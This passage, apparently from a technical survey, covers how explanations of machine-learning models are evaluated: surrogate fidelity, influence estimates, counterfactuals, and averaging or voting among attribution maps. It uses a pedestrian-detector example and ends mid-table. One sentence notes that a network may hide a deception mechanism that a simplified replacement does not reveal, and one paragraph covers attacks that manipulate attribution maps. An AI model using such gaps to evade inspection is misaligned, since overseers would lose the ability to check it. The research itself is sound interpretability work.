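The rule agrees with the detector on 950 images, a fidelity of 95%, although it uses none of the detector's three cues. They agree so often because most pedestrians in these images are at crossings. If every pedestrian were at a crossing and no crossing were empty, the fidelity would be 100%.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still mislead. They illustrate the danger with a bail model that uses race and gender, and a surrogate for it that mentions neither and refers to earlier jail terms instead. They also give a condition under which such a surrogate exists. Let a be the share of inputs on which the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with the model. Let b be the share on which the model disagrees with the best alternative model that avoids the unwanted features,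 and let c be the fidelity lost by also keeping those features out of a surrogate for that alternative. Some surrogate without the unwanted features then disagrees with the original model on at most

a + 2b + c

of the inputs. With a = 2%, b = 1% and c = 1%, its fidelity is at least 95%. The share b is small whenever the permitted features reveal the unwanted ones, as a postcode may reveal race.

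To expose the crossing rule, the engineer can erase the crossing from a picture and run both models again. Only the surrogate's decision changes. This test works only for features that someone already suspects. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* contrasts agreement on a finite set of points with a more thorough standard, that g(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain. The rule "outline, and head or legs" meets this standard for the detector. Checking this takes eight comparisons, or sixteen with the crossing included, but such a complete check is impossible for camera images.

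A surrogate's fidelity is also a poor guide to how well it predicts real outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how much of the variation in a network's numerical predictions a surrogate could reproduce. Some high-fidelity surrogates predicted the real outcomes worse than simple linear models trained directly on the data. The few cases where a surrogate and a network differ may be the ones that justified using a network.

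### Coverage and stability

A local surrogate needs to match the model only near one input. Suppose the neighbourhood of the image with all three cues consists of that image and the three versions with one cue removed. The detector raises an alarm for all of them except the one without an outline, so the rule "alarm if there is an outline" has a fidelity of 100% in this neighbourhood. The pedestrian with an umbrella behind a parked car shows the camera only an outline, which is two removals away from the original image. The rule predicts an alarm for this pedestrian, but the detector gives none. On a test set of such pedestrians, the rule's fidelity would be 0%.

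Coverage is the part of the input space for which a surrogate is meant to hold. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) treat it as a third quantity to trade against fidelity and simplicity. They trained a neural network on two interlocking crescents of points, then fitted linear surrogates to random points within a chosen radius of one input. Fidelity generally fell as the radius grew. One feature's coefficient was negative for small radii and positive for large ones. The radius could therefore determine whether a user was told that the feature counted for or against the decision, and explanation software usually chooses this setting without telling the user. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) argues that the neighbourhood controls what a surrogate's explanation means.

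For surrogates made of rules, coverage is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies. The single rule "crossing, therefore alarm" applies to 500 of the 1,000 street images and matches the detector's output on 95% of those. A rule set can look precise by leaving out difficult inputs, so in *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) report both precision and the F1-score, which also falls when the rules miss cases. They tested their rule-building method on 50 equally accurate models for each of 14 datasets, because such models can reach the same prediction for different reasons, and some are harder to explain than others.

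Stability under resampling is a separate check. Most local methods fit the surrogate to randomly altered inputs, so a second run may give a different explanation of the same decision. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to 200 newly sampled points, and plotted the mean and spread of the coefficients. If a coefficient's sign changes between refits, a single run is not enough to determine it. Agreement between refits is weaker evidence, since new samples of the same streets would keep producing the crossing rule.

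Testing a surrogate on more samples from the same source cannot show how it behaves on other kinds of data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares networks with simplified versions of themselves. The simplified versions behaved like the originals on familiar data but were less faithful on unfamiliar data, including programming languages absent from training. They often made the originals look worse at generalising than they were. An engineer using a surrogate in an argument about night driving therefore has to measure its fidelity on night images.

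Researchers who study the inside of networks face a similar difficulty when they replace part of a network with a more readable one that reproduces its internal signals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms. The original may therefore contain a mechanism for deception even if a search of the replacement finds none.

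### Retraining without the influential items

The obvious test of an influence estimate is to remove the training item, train again and measure how the loss on the test item changes. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) did this for several image networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For each network, they chose two test images and found the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on each. They removed these training images one at a time, each time continuing training from the original trained parameters for 6% of the original number of steps, and correlated the changes in loss with the estimates.

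The estimates were good for small networks and poor for large ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for the much larger ResNet-50. Without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, the small network's correlation fell to 0.35. But on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures, one mid-sized network did better without the penalty (0.73) than with it (0.63). The small network's correlations also varied between test images, from 0.38 to 0.92.

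On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images, but the measurement itself is doubtful. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, a change that can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. They suggest removing groups of photographs instead when testing models this large. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) argues more broadly that this retraining procedure is not valid for most applications of deep learning.

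### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, agree that the estimates match retraining badly, but they dispute the reason. They divide the mismatch into five parts. Three come from asking a different question:

- The calculation starts from the finished network, whereas full retraining starts from random parameters and may settle on a quite different solution.
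- A damping term, which keeps the calculation solvable, also holds the parameters near their present values.
- Developers usually stop training early, so retraining changes the network partly because it trains for longer.

The remaining two parts are true approximation errors, one from using a straight-line approximation and the other from solving the equations inexactly. The first three parts dominated in all the networks tested.

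They then wrote down the question that influence functions do answer, and called the result the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With θ_s as the finished parameters, N as the number of training items and z as the item to remove, it is the θ that minimises

(1/N) · Σ_i D( f(θ, x_i), f(θ_s, x_i) ) − (1/N) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ_s‖²

The first term penalises changes to the network's predictions on the training items, the second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third penalises movement away from the present parameters. In other words, the network forgets z while changing as little else as possible. The table gives the rank correlation of influence estimates with three possible reference results on MNIST, each from removing 20 random training items one at a time:

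| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals the individual figures are rough, but the pattern clearly shows that the calculation is reasonably accurate for the question Bae and colleagues formulated. Whether that question is useful depends on the task. They argue that answering it is enough for finding influential or mislabelled training items, and a developer who wants a shortlist of suspicious images can check each one by eye. Someone who wants to know whether the car's detector would still miss a certain pedestrian after retraining without those images needs the retraining result, which these estimates did not predict.

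### Retraining on many subsets

Most current studies remove many items at once and use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The evaluator draws random subsets S of the training data, trains a model on each and records its output on a test item q. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the attributions τ_i(q) of the training items in it. The score is the rank correlation between predictions and results, averaged over the test items:

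LDS = mean over q of corr_S( Σ_{i∈S} τ_i(q), F_q(S) )

F_q(S) is the output averaged over repeated training runs on the same subset, since chance factors such as data order also affect the result. Computing the score therefore takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) used 300 subsets and trained 40 networks on each, or 12,000 in total.

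Evaluators usually train only about five networks per subset, and the leftover noise lowers the score of even a perfect method. If λ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and R is the number of networks per subset, the expected correlation shrinks by a factor of

1 / √(1 + λ/R)

Vary and colleagues estimate λ at 3.43 for their CIFAR-10 networks and 0.39 for GPT-2, a small language model that they fine-tuned on the WikiText-2 text collection. With five networks per subset, perfect predictions would therefore score about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on WikiText-2, so raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare. They reproduced the usual five-network score with two to five times less retraining by estimating the noise from two networks per subset and correcting for it. In their GPT-2 experiment, EK-FAC, a widely used approximation of influence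 functions, had an LDS of 0.464.

Much higher scores are possible when the evaluator removes all randomness from training. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that a given training set always produces the same model. Their method differentiates backwards through the whole training run to get the exact influence of every training item. When they removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the method's LDS was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, which are designed to predict the average behaviour of newly trained models, not of one particular model.

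The exact calculation costs three to five times as much as training the model, and it has to be repeated for every test item. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share the cost. Their method SPELL runs a limited number of backward passes, each on a mixture of test items, and estimates the influences for all the items from the results. The table gives the LDS for 500 test items on CIFAR-10 and on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for language models:

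| Method | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | TinyStories, 1% removed | TinyStories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact influence, 500 passes | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL, 100 passes | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SPELL, 50 passes | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Influence in deep networks is thus predictable, at least for small random removals, but accurate prediction still takes a lot of computation. It also requires the full training record and a training procedure whose results vary smoothly with small changes to the data. Many standard procedures do not meet this condition, and a carmaker that buys a finished detector is unlikely to have either the record or a suitable procedure.

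Because the LDS uses random subsets, even a high score does not directly test the effect of removing one image or a deliberately chosen group, such as every picture taken in fog. The score also tests only the sum of the attributions in each subset. Suppose two training images show nearly the same night scene and two others show nearly the same rain scene, and the detector passes a test only if it has trained on at least one of each. Of the six ways to keep two of the four images, four lead to a pass and two to a failure. The images are equally important by symmetry, so every pair has the same summed attribution, and the sums cannot distinguish a pass from a failure. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) discusses a case with the same four-to-two split, in which a model that directly predicts each subset's result ranks the subsets perfectly.

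### Counterfactuals: validity, closeness and realism

Dembinsky and colleagues list a 2024 review that found 66 measures for counterfactuals. Three basic properties are worth separating:

- **Validity** means that the model really does change its decision. One run on the changed input settles this, which makes it the easiest claim in the field to verify.
- **Closeness** is the distance between the original and the changed input. An evaluator can undo each change in turn and run the model again, and any change that turns out to be unnecessary shows that the counterfactual was not the closest. Passing this check does not rule out a closer one of a different kind.
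- **Realism** means that the changed input could actually occur. This is the hardest to measure, because it requires some model of what real inputs look like, and that model can be wrong too.

These properties can conflict. Painting a grey patch over a pedestrian's torso may hide the outline from the detector and stop the alarm. That counterfactual is valid and close to the original but not realistic. A realistic image with a head and legs but no upright outline might show a person in a wheelchair, but it would differ from the original in far more pixels. Choosing counterfactuals for closeness alone can favour adversarial examples, which Jia and colleagues describe as small, often imperceptible changes that make a model answer incorrectly. Such a change is valid and extremely close but tells a clinician or an engineer almost nothing about which visible features the model uses.

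A true counterfactual can also mislead about the reason for a decision. Suppose image-editing software removes a pedestrian together with the pedestrian's shadow, and the alarm stops. The counterfactual is valid, close and realistic, but the alarm would also stop if the model detected only shadows. Most people would still conclude that the model had recognised the person. To tell which of the two the model responds to, the evaluator has to remove the shadow and the person separately.

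Reporting only some counterfactuals can also mislead a safety reviewer. If a supplier reports only that removing the outline ends the detector's alarm, the statement is true, but the reviewer doesn't learn about the pedestrian with the umbrella. Reviewers should therefore ask for several different counterfactuals and an account of how the supplier searched for them.

### What prototypes could predict

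An evaluator can test a prototype explanation only after turning it into a prediction. For example, the evaluator can predict that the model will give each new input the same decision it gives the most similar prototype. The prototypes then form a surrogate, and the evaluator can measure its fidelity.

Two prototypes for the detector are an image with all three cues, which causes an alarm, and an image with none, which does not. If similarity is the number of matching cues, the nearest prototype correctly predicts the detector's decision for seven of the eight cue combinations. The exception is a head and legs without an outline, as with the person in the wheelchair, where the nearest prototype predicts an alarm but the detector gives none. Adding this case as a third prototype brings agreement to eight out of eight.

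Which training example is chosen depends on how similarity is measured. Jia and colleagues mention the option of choosing the example that the trained model treats as most similar, which is more relevant to the model's behaviour than similarity between pixels. An evaluator could also test the reason a reader is likely to infer from an example. If the prototype for a red ball is another red ball, the reader may infer that colour mattered, and the evaluator could check this by changing the new ball's colour and running the model again. Finally, the evaluator could apply the shuffled-label test. If the prototypes stay the same for a model trained on shuffled labels, they cannot explain what the original model learned.

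A test of influence cannot replace these checks, because a training item can be influential without being typical, as Jia and colleagues point out. The table sets out what each kind of explanation claims and what its usual test can miss:

| Family | Claim | Test | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global surrogate | The simpler model makes the same decisions | Fidelity and coverage on stated inputs | Correlated features can replace the real ones |
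| Local surrogate | The simpler model matches near this input | Fidelity within a stated radius, repeated on fresh samples | Behaviour outside the radius |
| Influence estimate | Removing these items would change the output by this much | Retraining without them, or LDS | Training noise, joint effects and deliberately chosen groups |
| Counterfactual | This change reverses the decision | One model run, plus checks of closeness and realism | Which part of the change mattered, and other counterfactuals |
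| Prototype | The model treats this case like these cases | Predicting decisions from the nearest prototype | Which similarity the model used |

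## Experiments on averaging and voting among attribution maps

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and finance. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. An obvious remedy is to combine the maps, and several groups have tested averaging and voting. Their results depend heavily on how they set the weights and which score they used to judge the combined map.

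### How often the methods disagree

All but one of the interviewees thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. LIME, for example, returns the weights of a linear model, and SHAP returns shares of the output. These interviewees looked at the top five to ten features instead, and considered two methods to disagree when they picked different features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

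Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two methods have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same position. If one method's top three features are outline, head and legs, and another's are outline, legs and zebra crossing, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 1/3. Two more measures also consider the signs, and the last two compare the order of features the user chooses.

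They applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by regression), plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, most of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. For a network that sorts news sentences by topic, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same image segments, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. The size of the features may therefore account for some of the disagreement.

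Some of the disagreement between methods is systematic. On COMPAS, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed. This split matches a difference in how the methods are calculated, since only the second pair multiplies gradients by the input.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of the responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Krishna's team picked the pairs, so this figure does not estimate how often methods disagree in practice. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was offered, and gradient times input in 7.0% of the cases where that was offered. Explaining their choices, they cited the method's theory or how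 recent it was in 33% of cases, said they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition in 32%, and said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data in 23%.

None of these reasons is evidence about the network in question. One participant remarked that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. If the network did rely on age and race, the odd-looking explanation should be kept. Of the 14 participants who met disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve them, and only 14% proposed measuring fidelity.

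### Rules for merging maps

The simplest rule is the plain mean. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, tested it alongside a version that gives less weight to pixels on which the methods disagree:

mean_i = (1/J) · Σ_j E_ij

penalised_i = mean_i / (σ_i + ε)

E_ij is the value that method j gives to pixel i, J is the number of methods, σ_i is the standard deviation of the J values for that pixel, and ε is a constant that prevents division by very small numbers.

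In these experiments, each map is rescaled before averaging so that its values add up to 1. Rescaling can affect the result as much as averaging does. For the pedestrian detector, it turns the leave-one-out attribution (2, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0) and the Shapley attribution (2, 0.5, 0.5) into (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Their mean, multiplied by 3 to match the detector's score, is (2.5, 0.25, 0.25). This merged attribution gives the body outline 2.5 points, although both original methods gave it 2. Its infidelity over all seven removals is 1/4, compared with 3/28 for the mean of the original attributions and 1/7 for Shapley alone.

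The penalty for disagreement assumes that disagreement indicates error, but for the detector's redundant head and legs, the two methods disagree although both are correct. The penalty was mild in Rieger and Hansen's experiments because they set ε, after trying several values, to ten times the average standard deviation. The rule divides the value of a pixel with average disagreement by 11 times the average standard deviation, and that of a pixel with twice as much disagreement by 12 times, a difference of about 8%.

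Bhatt and colleagues merge explanations by finding the one closest to all of them. This is the mean when closeness is measured by squared distance and the median when it is measured by absolute distance. A single extreme map can't move the median far. They also point out that an average can be harder to read than the explanations it combines. If one method gives all the credit to the first of two features and another gives it all to the second, each explanation is as simple as possible, but their mean splits the credit evenly, which makes it as complex as possible.

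Another of their rules averages over inputs instead of methods. To explain a case x, it takes the Shapley values φ(z) of the most similar cases z in the data and gives more weight to the closer ones:

φ̄(x) = [ Σ_z φ(z) / ρ(x, z) ] / [ Σ_z 1 / ρ(x, z) ]

where ρ is the distance between two cases. This made explanations more stable. The average distance between the explanations of nearby cases fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on census data and from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital records used to predict sepsis.

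The gain comes from describing neighbouring inputs, which may differ from the case being explained. For example, three inputs each differ by one cue from the detector's image, (1, 1, 1). Their Shapley attributions are (2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), which average to (4/3, 1/2, 1/2). This merged attribution sums to 7/3, the neighbours' average score, but the image scored 3.

Voting rules use only the order of the features, which avoids the problem of scale. In a Borda count, each method gives a feature one point for every feature ranked below it, and the totals determine the merged ranking. Reciprocal rank fusion sums scores that shrink as a feature's rank gets worse, so it rewards features that some methods put near the top. The Kemeny–Young rule chooses the ranking that reverses the fewest of the methods' pairwise orderings. The Schulze method also compares features in pairs. All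 of these rules discard the sizes of the attributions, so their results cannot predict how far the output will fall.

### How plain averages perform

Rieger and Hansen compared their two rules with six single methods on five networks trained on ImageNet. They divided each picture into about 300 segments, removed the segments in order of importance and measured how quickly the output fell. On ResNet101, the mean scored 81.1 and the penalised mean 81.2, compared with 77.8 for the best single method (higher is better). The advantage was much smaller on VGG19, where the two rules scored 86.6 and 86.7 against 86.1, and on ResNet50 the plain mean only tied with Guided Backpropagation. On the simpler MNIST digits, averaging did no better than the best single method.

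With averaging, nobody has to know the best method in advance. GradCAM was the best single method on three of the five networks, Guided Backpropagation on one and SmoothGrad on another, while the averages did at least as well as the best single method on all five. Rieger and Hansen justify averaging by assuming that a true explanation exists and that every method estimates it equally well. The detector's two correct but different attributions do not fit these assumptions.

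They also tested deliberate manipulation, in which an attacker alters an image slightly so that the network's output stays the same but the attribution map resembles that of another image. Averaging made these attacks harder but did not prevent them. In 100 attacks on VGG16, the correlation with the attacker's target map rose by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods and by 0.54 for an average of three, even though the attacker knew how the average was made.

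### Weights fitted to a score

Decker and colleagues found that plain averages often did worse than the best single method. They merged seven attribution methods on 500 ImageNet pictures, choosing new weights for each picture from 50 altered copies and testing the result on 200 fresh ones. One set of weights minimised infidelity, the squared error in predicting how the output changes. Another minimised average sensitivity, which measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly:

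sensitivity(φ) = E_ε ‖ φ(x) − φ(x + ε) ‖²

Here ε is random noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The table compares the best single method, the plain mean and the weights fitted to each score. Lower is better for every score.

| Score | Network | Best single method | Plain mean | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | VGG16 | 0.515 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.596 | 0.424 |
| Average sensitivity | AlexNet | 0.430 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.480 | 0.349 |
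| Average sensitivity | ResNet18 | 0.483 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| Average sensitivity | MobileNetV2 | 0.747 (VarGrad) | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| Average sensitivity | MLPMixer | 0.554 (VarGrad) | 0.663 | 0.473 |
| Infidelity | DenseNet121 | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| Infidelity | ResNet18 | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| Infidelity | MobileNetV2 | 0.478 (GradCAM) | 0.479 | 0.443 |
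| Infidelity | DeiT | 0.385 (GradCAM) | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Infidelity | SwinT | 0.367 (SmoothGrad) | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain mean did worse than the best single method in nine of the ten rows. This is consistent with the averaging theorem, which guarantees only that a mean does at least as well as its members do on average. On VGG16, the seven methods had an average sensitivity of 0.81, while the mean map had a sensitivity of 0.596, a clear improvement on picking a method at random. The fitted weights gave the best result in every row. Their advantage was smaller elsewhere. On a set of skin images, their sensitivity was 0.389, compared with 0.390 for the best single method.

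Low sensitivity does not necessarily make a map good, since a map that never changed would have a sensitivity of zero. Guided Backpropagation was the most stable single method on three networks, but it failed the original weight randomisation test. Weights fitted only to sensitivity can therefore favour a method because it responds too little to the model. Decker and colleagues recommend minimising sensitivity and infidelity together when both matter. This gave a sensitivity of 0.456 on VGG16 and an infidelity of 2.729 on ResNet18, still better than any single method.

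Most of the benefit came from the first few methods. On ResNet18, infidelity fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three, but only to 2.43 with seven. Combining different types of methods also helped a little. Infidelity was 2.82 with three gradient-based methods, 2.92 with three methods that alter the input, and 2.76 with all six.

### Do other scores confirm the improvement?

The results in the table come from fresh samples, but they are measured with the same score that Decker and colleagues used to fit the weights. They show that 50 samples are enough to fit the weights to that score, but not whether the merged map is a better explanation in any other sense.

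Further tests on ResNet18 give a mixed answer. The weights fitted to infidelity used blurring to remove pixels, and they still did best when the evaluators replaced the pixels with zeros (2.82, against 3.14 for the best single method). But this changes only one detail of the score. ROAD, which removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, is a more independent check. Averaged over nine removal levels, the network's confidence in the correct class fell by these amounts, where a larger fall is better:

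| Map | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Weights fitted to sensitivity | 10.37 |
| Weights fitted to both scores | 10.25 |
| Best single method (VarGrad) | 9.84 |
| Plain mean | 9.57 |
| Weights fitted to infidelity | 9.50 |

The weights fitted to one faithfulness score thus did worse than the plain mean on another, while the weights fitted to stability did best. One possible reason is that stable maps tend to be smoother, and blurring a map usually improves its ROAD score. This is only a guess, because Decker and colleagues did not measure how smooth their maps were. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that the number of available scores leaves users unsure how to proceed, and fitting weights to one of them does not solve this problem.

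Fitting separate weights for every image also makes the maps harder to compare. For most methods in these experiments, the weight ranged over almost the whole interval from 0 to 1 across images. Two maps may therefore differ because the network used different features or because the mixture changed. The sensitivity formula that Decker and colleagues minimise keeps the weights fixed while the image changes, so recalculating them for the altered image could produce a larger difference.

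In *Towards Model-Agnostic Ensemble Explanations*, Bobek, Bałaga and Nalepa (2021) weighted LIME and SHAP for each case by quality scores that included stability. They found that the merged explanations were overall no more stable than SHAP alone, or even less stable. Changes in the weights can make a merged explanation unstable even when both methods are perfectly stable. As an extreme example, suppose one method always returns (1, 0) and another always returns (0, 1). If the best weights switch from the first method to the second between two nearly identical images, the merged explanation jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

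### Voting and the noise assumption

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026), Xu, Anguita and colleagues asked when a vote among methods should work. They ran ten attribution methods, converted each map into a ranking of patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and merged the rankings. To evaluate the merged ranking, they masked its top 20 patches with an average colour and computed two scores, for which lower is better. The masking score measures how well the network still classifies the pictures, and the prediction-change score compares its predictions before and after masking, whether or not they were correct.

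The theory behind the voting rules assumes that there is one true ranking π* and that each method reports a noisy copy π of it, with probability

P(π | π*) ∝ exp( −γ · d(π, π*) )

where d is the distance between the two rankings and γ controls how quickly large errors become rare. If γ is 0.5, each extra unit of distance multiplies the probability by about 0.61. A method that is wrong in a consistent way, by ranking strong edges first for instance, does not fit this description. The theory also assumes that the methods make their errors independently.

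Nobody knows the true ranking, so Xu and colleagues replace it with the result of the vote. They start with the top-ranked methods, merge them, and measure how far each method's ranking lies from the merged one across many images. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between an observed and an expected distribution, then checks whether these distances follow the exponential pattern. The filter keeps the smallest group of top methods that passes. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on DermaMNIST, a collection of skin images:

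| Map | ImageNet, masking | ImageNet, prediction change | DermaMNIST, masking | DermaMNIST, prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single map | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Plain average of all ten | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda, all ten | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Kemeny–Young, all ten | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kemeny–Young, filtered | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

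The plain average was worse than the best single map on both scores for both datasets. Filtering improved the Borda count in all four cases. On DermaMNIST, the filtered votes did better than the best single map on both scores, but on ImageNet they did so only on the masking score. On ImageNet's prediction-change score, the best single map did better than filtered Borda (0.34 versus 0.37), and filtering made the Kemeny–Young result slightly worse. Xu and colleagues call the results preliminary.

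The paper attributes the improvement to the noise model, but the filter also removes the lower-ranked methods. A vote among the best few might beat a vote among all ten even if the methods' errors did not follow that model. Comparing the filtered group with groups of top methods that fail the test would help separate the two explanations. The paper also does not specify which score determines the top methods. If it was the masking score, the same score was used both to select the methods and to evaluate the result.

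### When methods share a flaw

The filter's test cannot detect an error that most of the methods share, because it measures their distance from their own merged ranking. Suppose the pedestrian detector's image also contains a zebra crossing, which the formula ignores. Two faithful methods rank the outline first, then the head, the legs and the crossing. Three others respond mostly to strong edges and rank the crossing first, then the outline, the head and the legs. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, the Borda totals are:

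| Cue | Two faithful methods | Three edge-driven methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Crossing | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Head | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Legs | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The Borda count ranks an irrelevant crossing above the head. The Kemeny–Young and Schulze rules even rank the crossing first, because most of the methods rank it above every other cue. Adding enough edge-driven methods puts the crossing first under Borda too.

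Real collections of methods are often lopsided in this way. Eight of the ten methods that Xu and colleagues used pass signals backwards through the network, and only two hide parts of the image. Krishna and colleagues' results also suggest that some gradient-based methods will almost always vote the same way. Xu and colleagues tested the independence assumption by training separate models on separate parts of the data, and found no meaningful difference in the merged explanations. But this made the models independent, while someone explaining a single finished detector has to apply every method to the same model.

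Fitted weights offer more protection than a vote, because model runs determine how much each method counts. In the example, removing the crossing never changes the score, so any credit for the crossing increases the infidelity. The fitted weights would therefore favour the two faithful methods. This works only if at least one method is free of the flaw and the tested removals expose it. If no evaluator removes the crossing on its own, the weights may not correct the mistake.

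### Cost, and choosing one method by purpose

Merging requires a map from every method, and fitting the weights requires further model runs. With seven methods on VGG16 and a single graphics card, Decker and colleagues took an average of 0.79 seconds per image to find weights for infidelity and 22.57 seconds to find weights for sensitivity. Sensitivity takes much longer because it requires new maps from all the methods for each altered image, whereas infidelity only requires new outputs from the network. For 1,000 test images, finding the weights would take about 13 minutes for infidelity and more than six hours for sensitivity. Both are fast enough for a safety review before release but too slow for live video in a car.

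A stronger reason for using one method is that the merged map may not measure what the reviewer wants to know. For the detector's head, the average of the leave-one-out and Shapley values is 0.25, which is neither the effect of removing the head nor its share of the score. Averaging also hides the disagreement between the methods, which would have shown the reviewer that another cue can replace the head.

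Choosing a method by purpose also requires deciding how to represent an absent feature. Bhatt and colleagues tested six methods on the sepsis data by removing ten features at a time and measuring faithfulness correlation. When they replaced the features with zeros, DeepLift, which compares the network's internal signals with those for a baseline input, scored highest at 0.84. When they used average values instead, a sampling estimate of Shapley values scored highest at 0.58. An engineer who wants to know how the model would behave if a sensor failed and returned zeros should use the first result, while a clinician comparing a patient with a typical one should use the second.

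Merging attribution maps makes more sense when their purpose can be scored. If a reviewer needs to predict how the output will change under a stated set of removals, it is reasonable to use weights fitted to infidelity on those removals, provided that the best single method is also tested on fresh samples. Averaging across models is more useful for studying the data than for reviewing one finished detector. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), for example, combines attributions from several models trained on tabular data, including nearest-neighbour and random forest models, to reduce disagreement between explanations.

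## Studies that join attributions, rules and examples

Averaging and voting work only on outputs of the same kind, such as two lists of numbers for the same pixels. An attribution is a list of numbers, a rule is a condition and an example is a case, so researchers combine them in other ways. Some feed the output of one method into another, for instance to turn attributions into rules. Others show several kinds of explanation side by side, or use one kind to test another.

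### From many attributions to one set of rules

CFIRE, the rule-building method of Müller and colleagues, starts from local attributions on tabular data and ends with a global surrogate. It treats each class separately, in five steps:

1. Collect the inputs that the model assigns to the class.
2. Run an attribution method on each input, and list the features that account for more than 1% of the total attribution.
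3. Search the lists for groups of features that recur in at least 1% of them.
4. For each group, take the inputs whose lists contain it and find the range of values that each feature in the group covers. These ranges form a box. If the box also contains inputs from other classes, a decision tree splits it into smaller boxes.
5. Pick a small number of boxes that together cover the class. Each box is a rule, such as "income between 20 and 40 and age between 30 and 50".

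The number of recurring groups can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the third step keeps only closed groups. A group is closed if adding any other feature would make it appear in fewer lists.

The pedestrian detector raises an alarm for three inputs: all three cues, outline and head, and outline and legs. Their Shapley attributions are (2, 0.5, 0.5), (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Suppose a group must appear in at least two of the three lists. The head alone appears twice but is not closed, because every list with the head also contains the outline. The same is true of the legs. The closed groups are the outline alone, outline and head, and outline and legs. The box for the outline alone also contains the image with only an outline, which causes no alarm, and it has no second feature to split on. The other two boxes contain only alarms, so the resulting rule is "outline and head,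 or outline and legs", which matches the detector exactly.

Müller and colleagues compared CFIRE with two other methods on their 14 datasets and 700 neural networks. CEGA also searches for recurring features, but in groups of at most three and only for two-class problems. Anchors builds a rule for one input at a time, adding conditions until the model's decision rarely changes when the other features vary. The table gives the F1-score against the network's own decisions on new inputs, with the average number of rules in brackets:

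| Dataset | CFIRE | CEGA | Anchors, limited to CFIRE's size | Anchors, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
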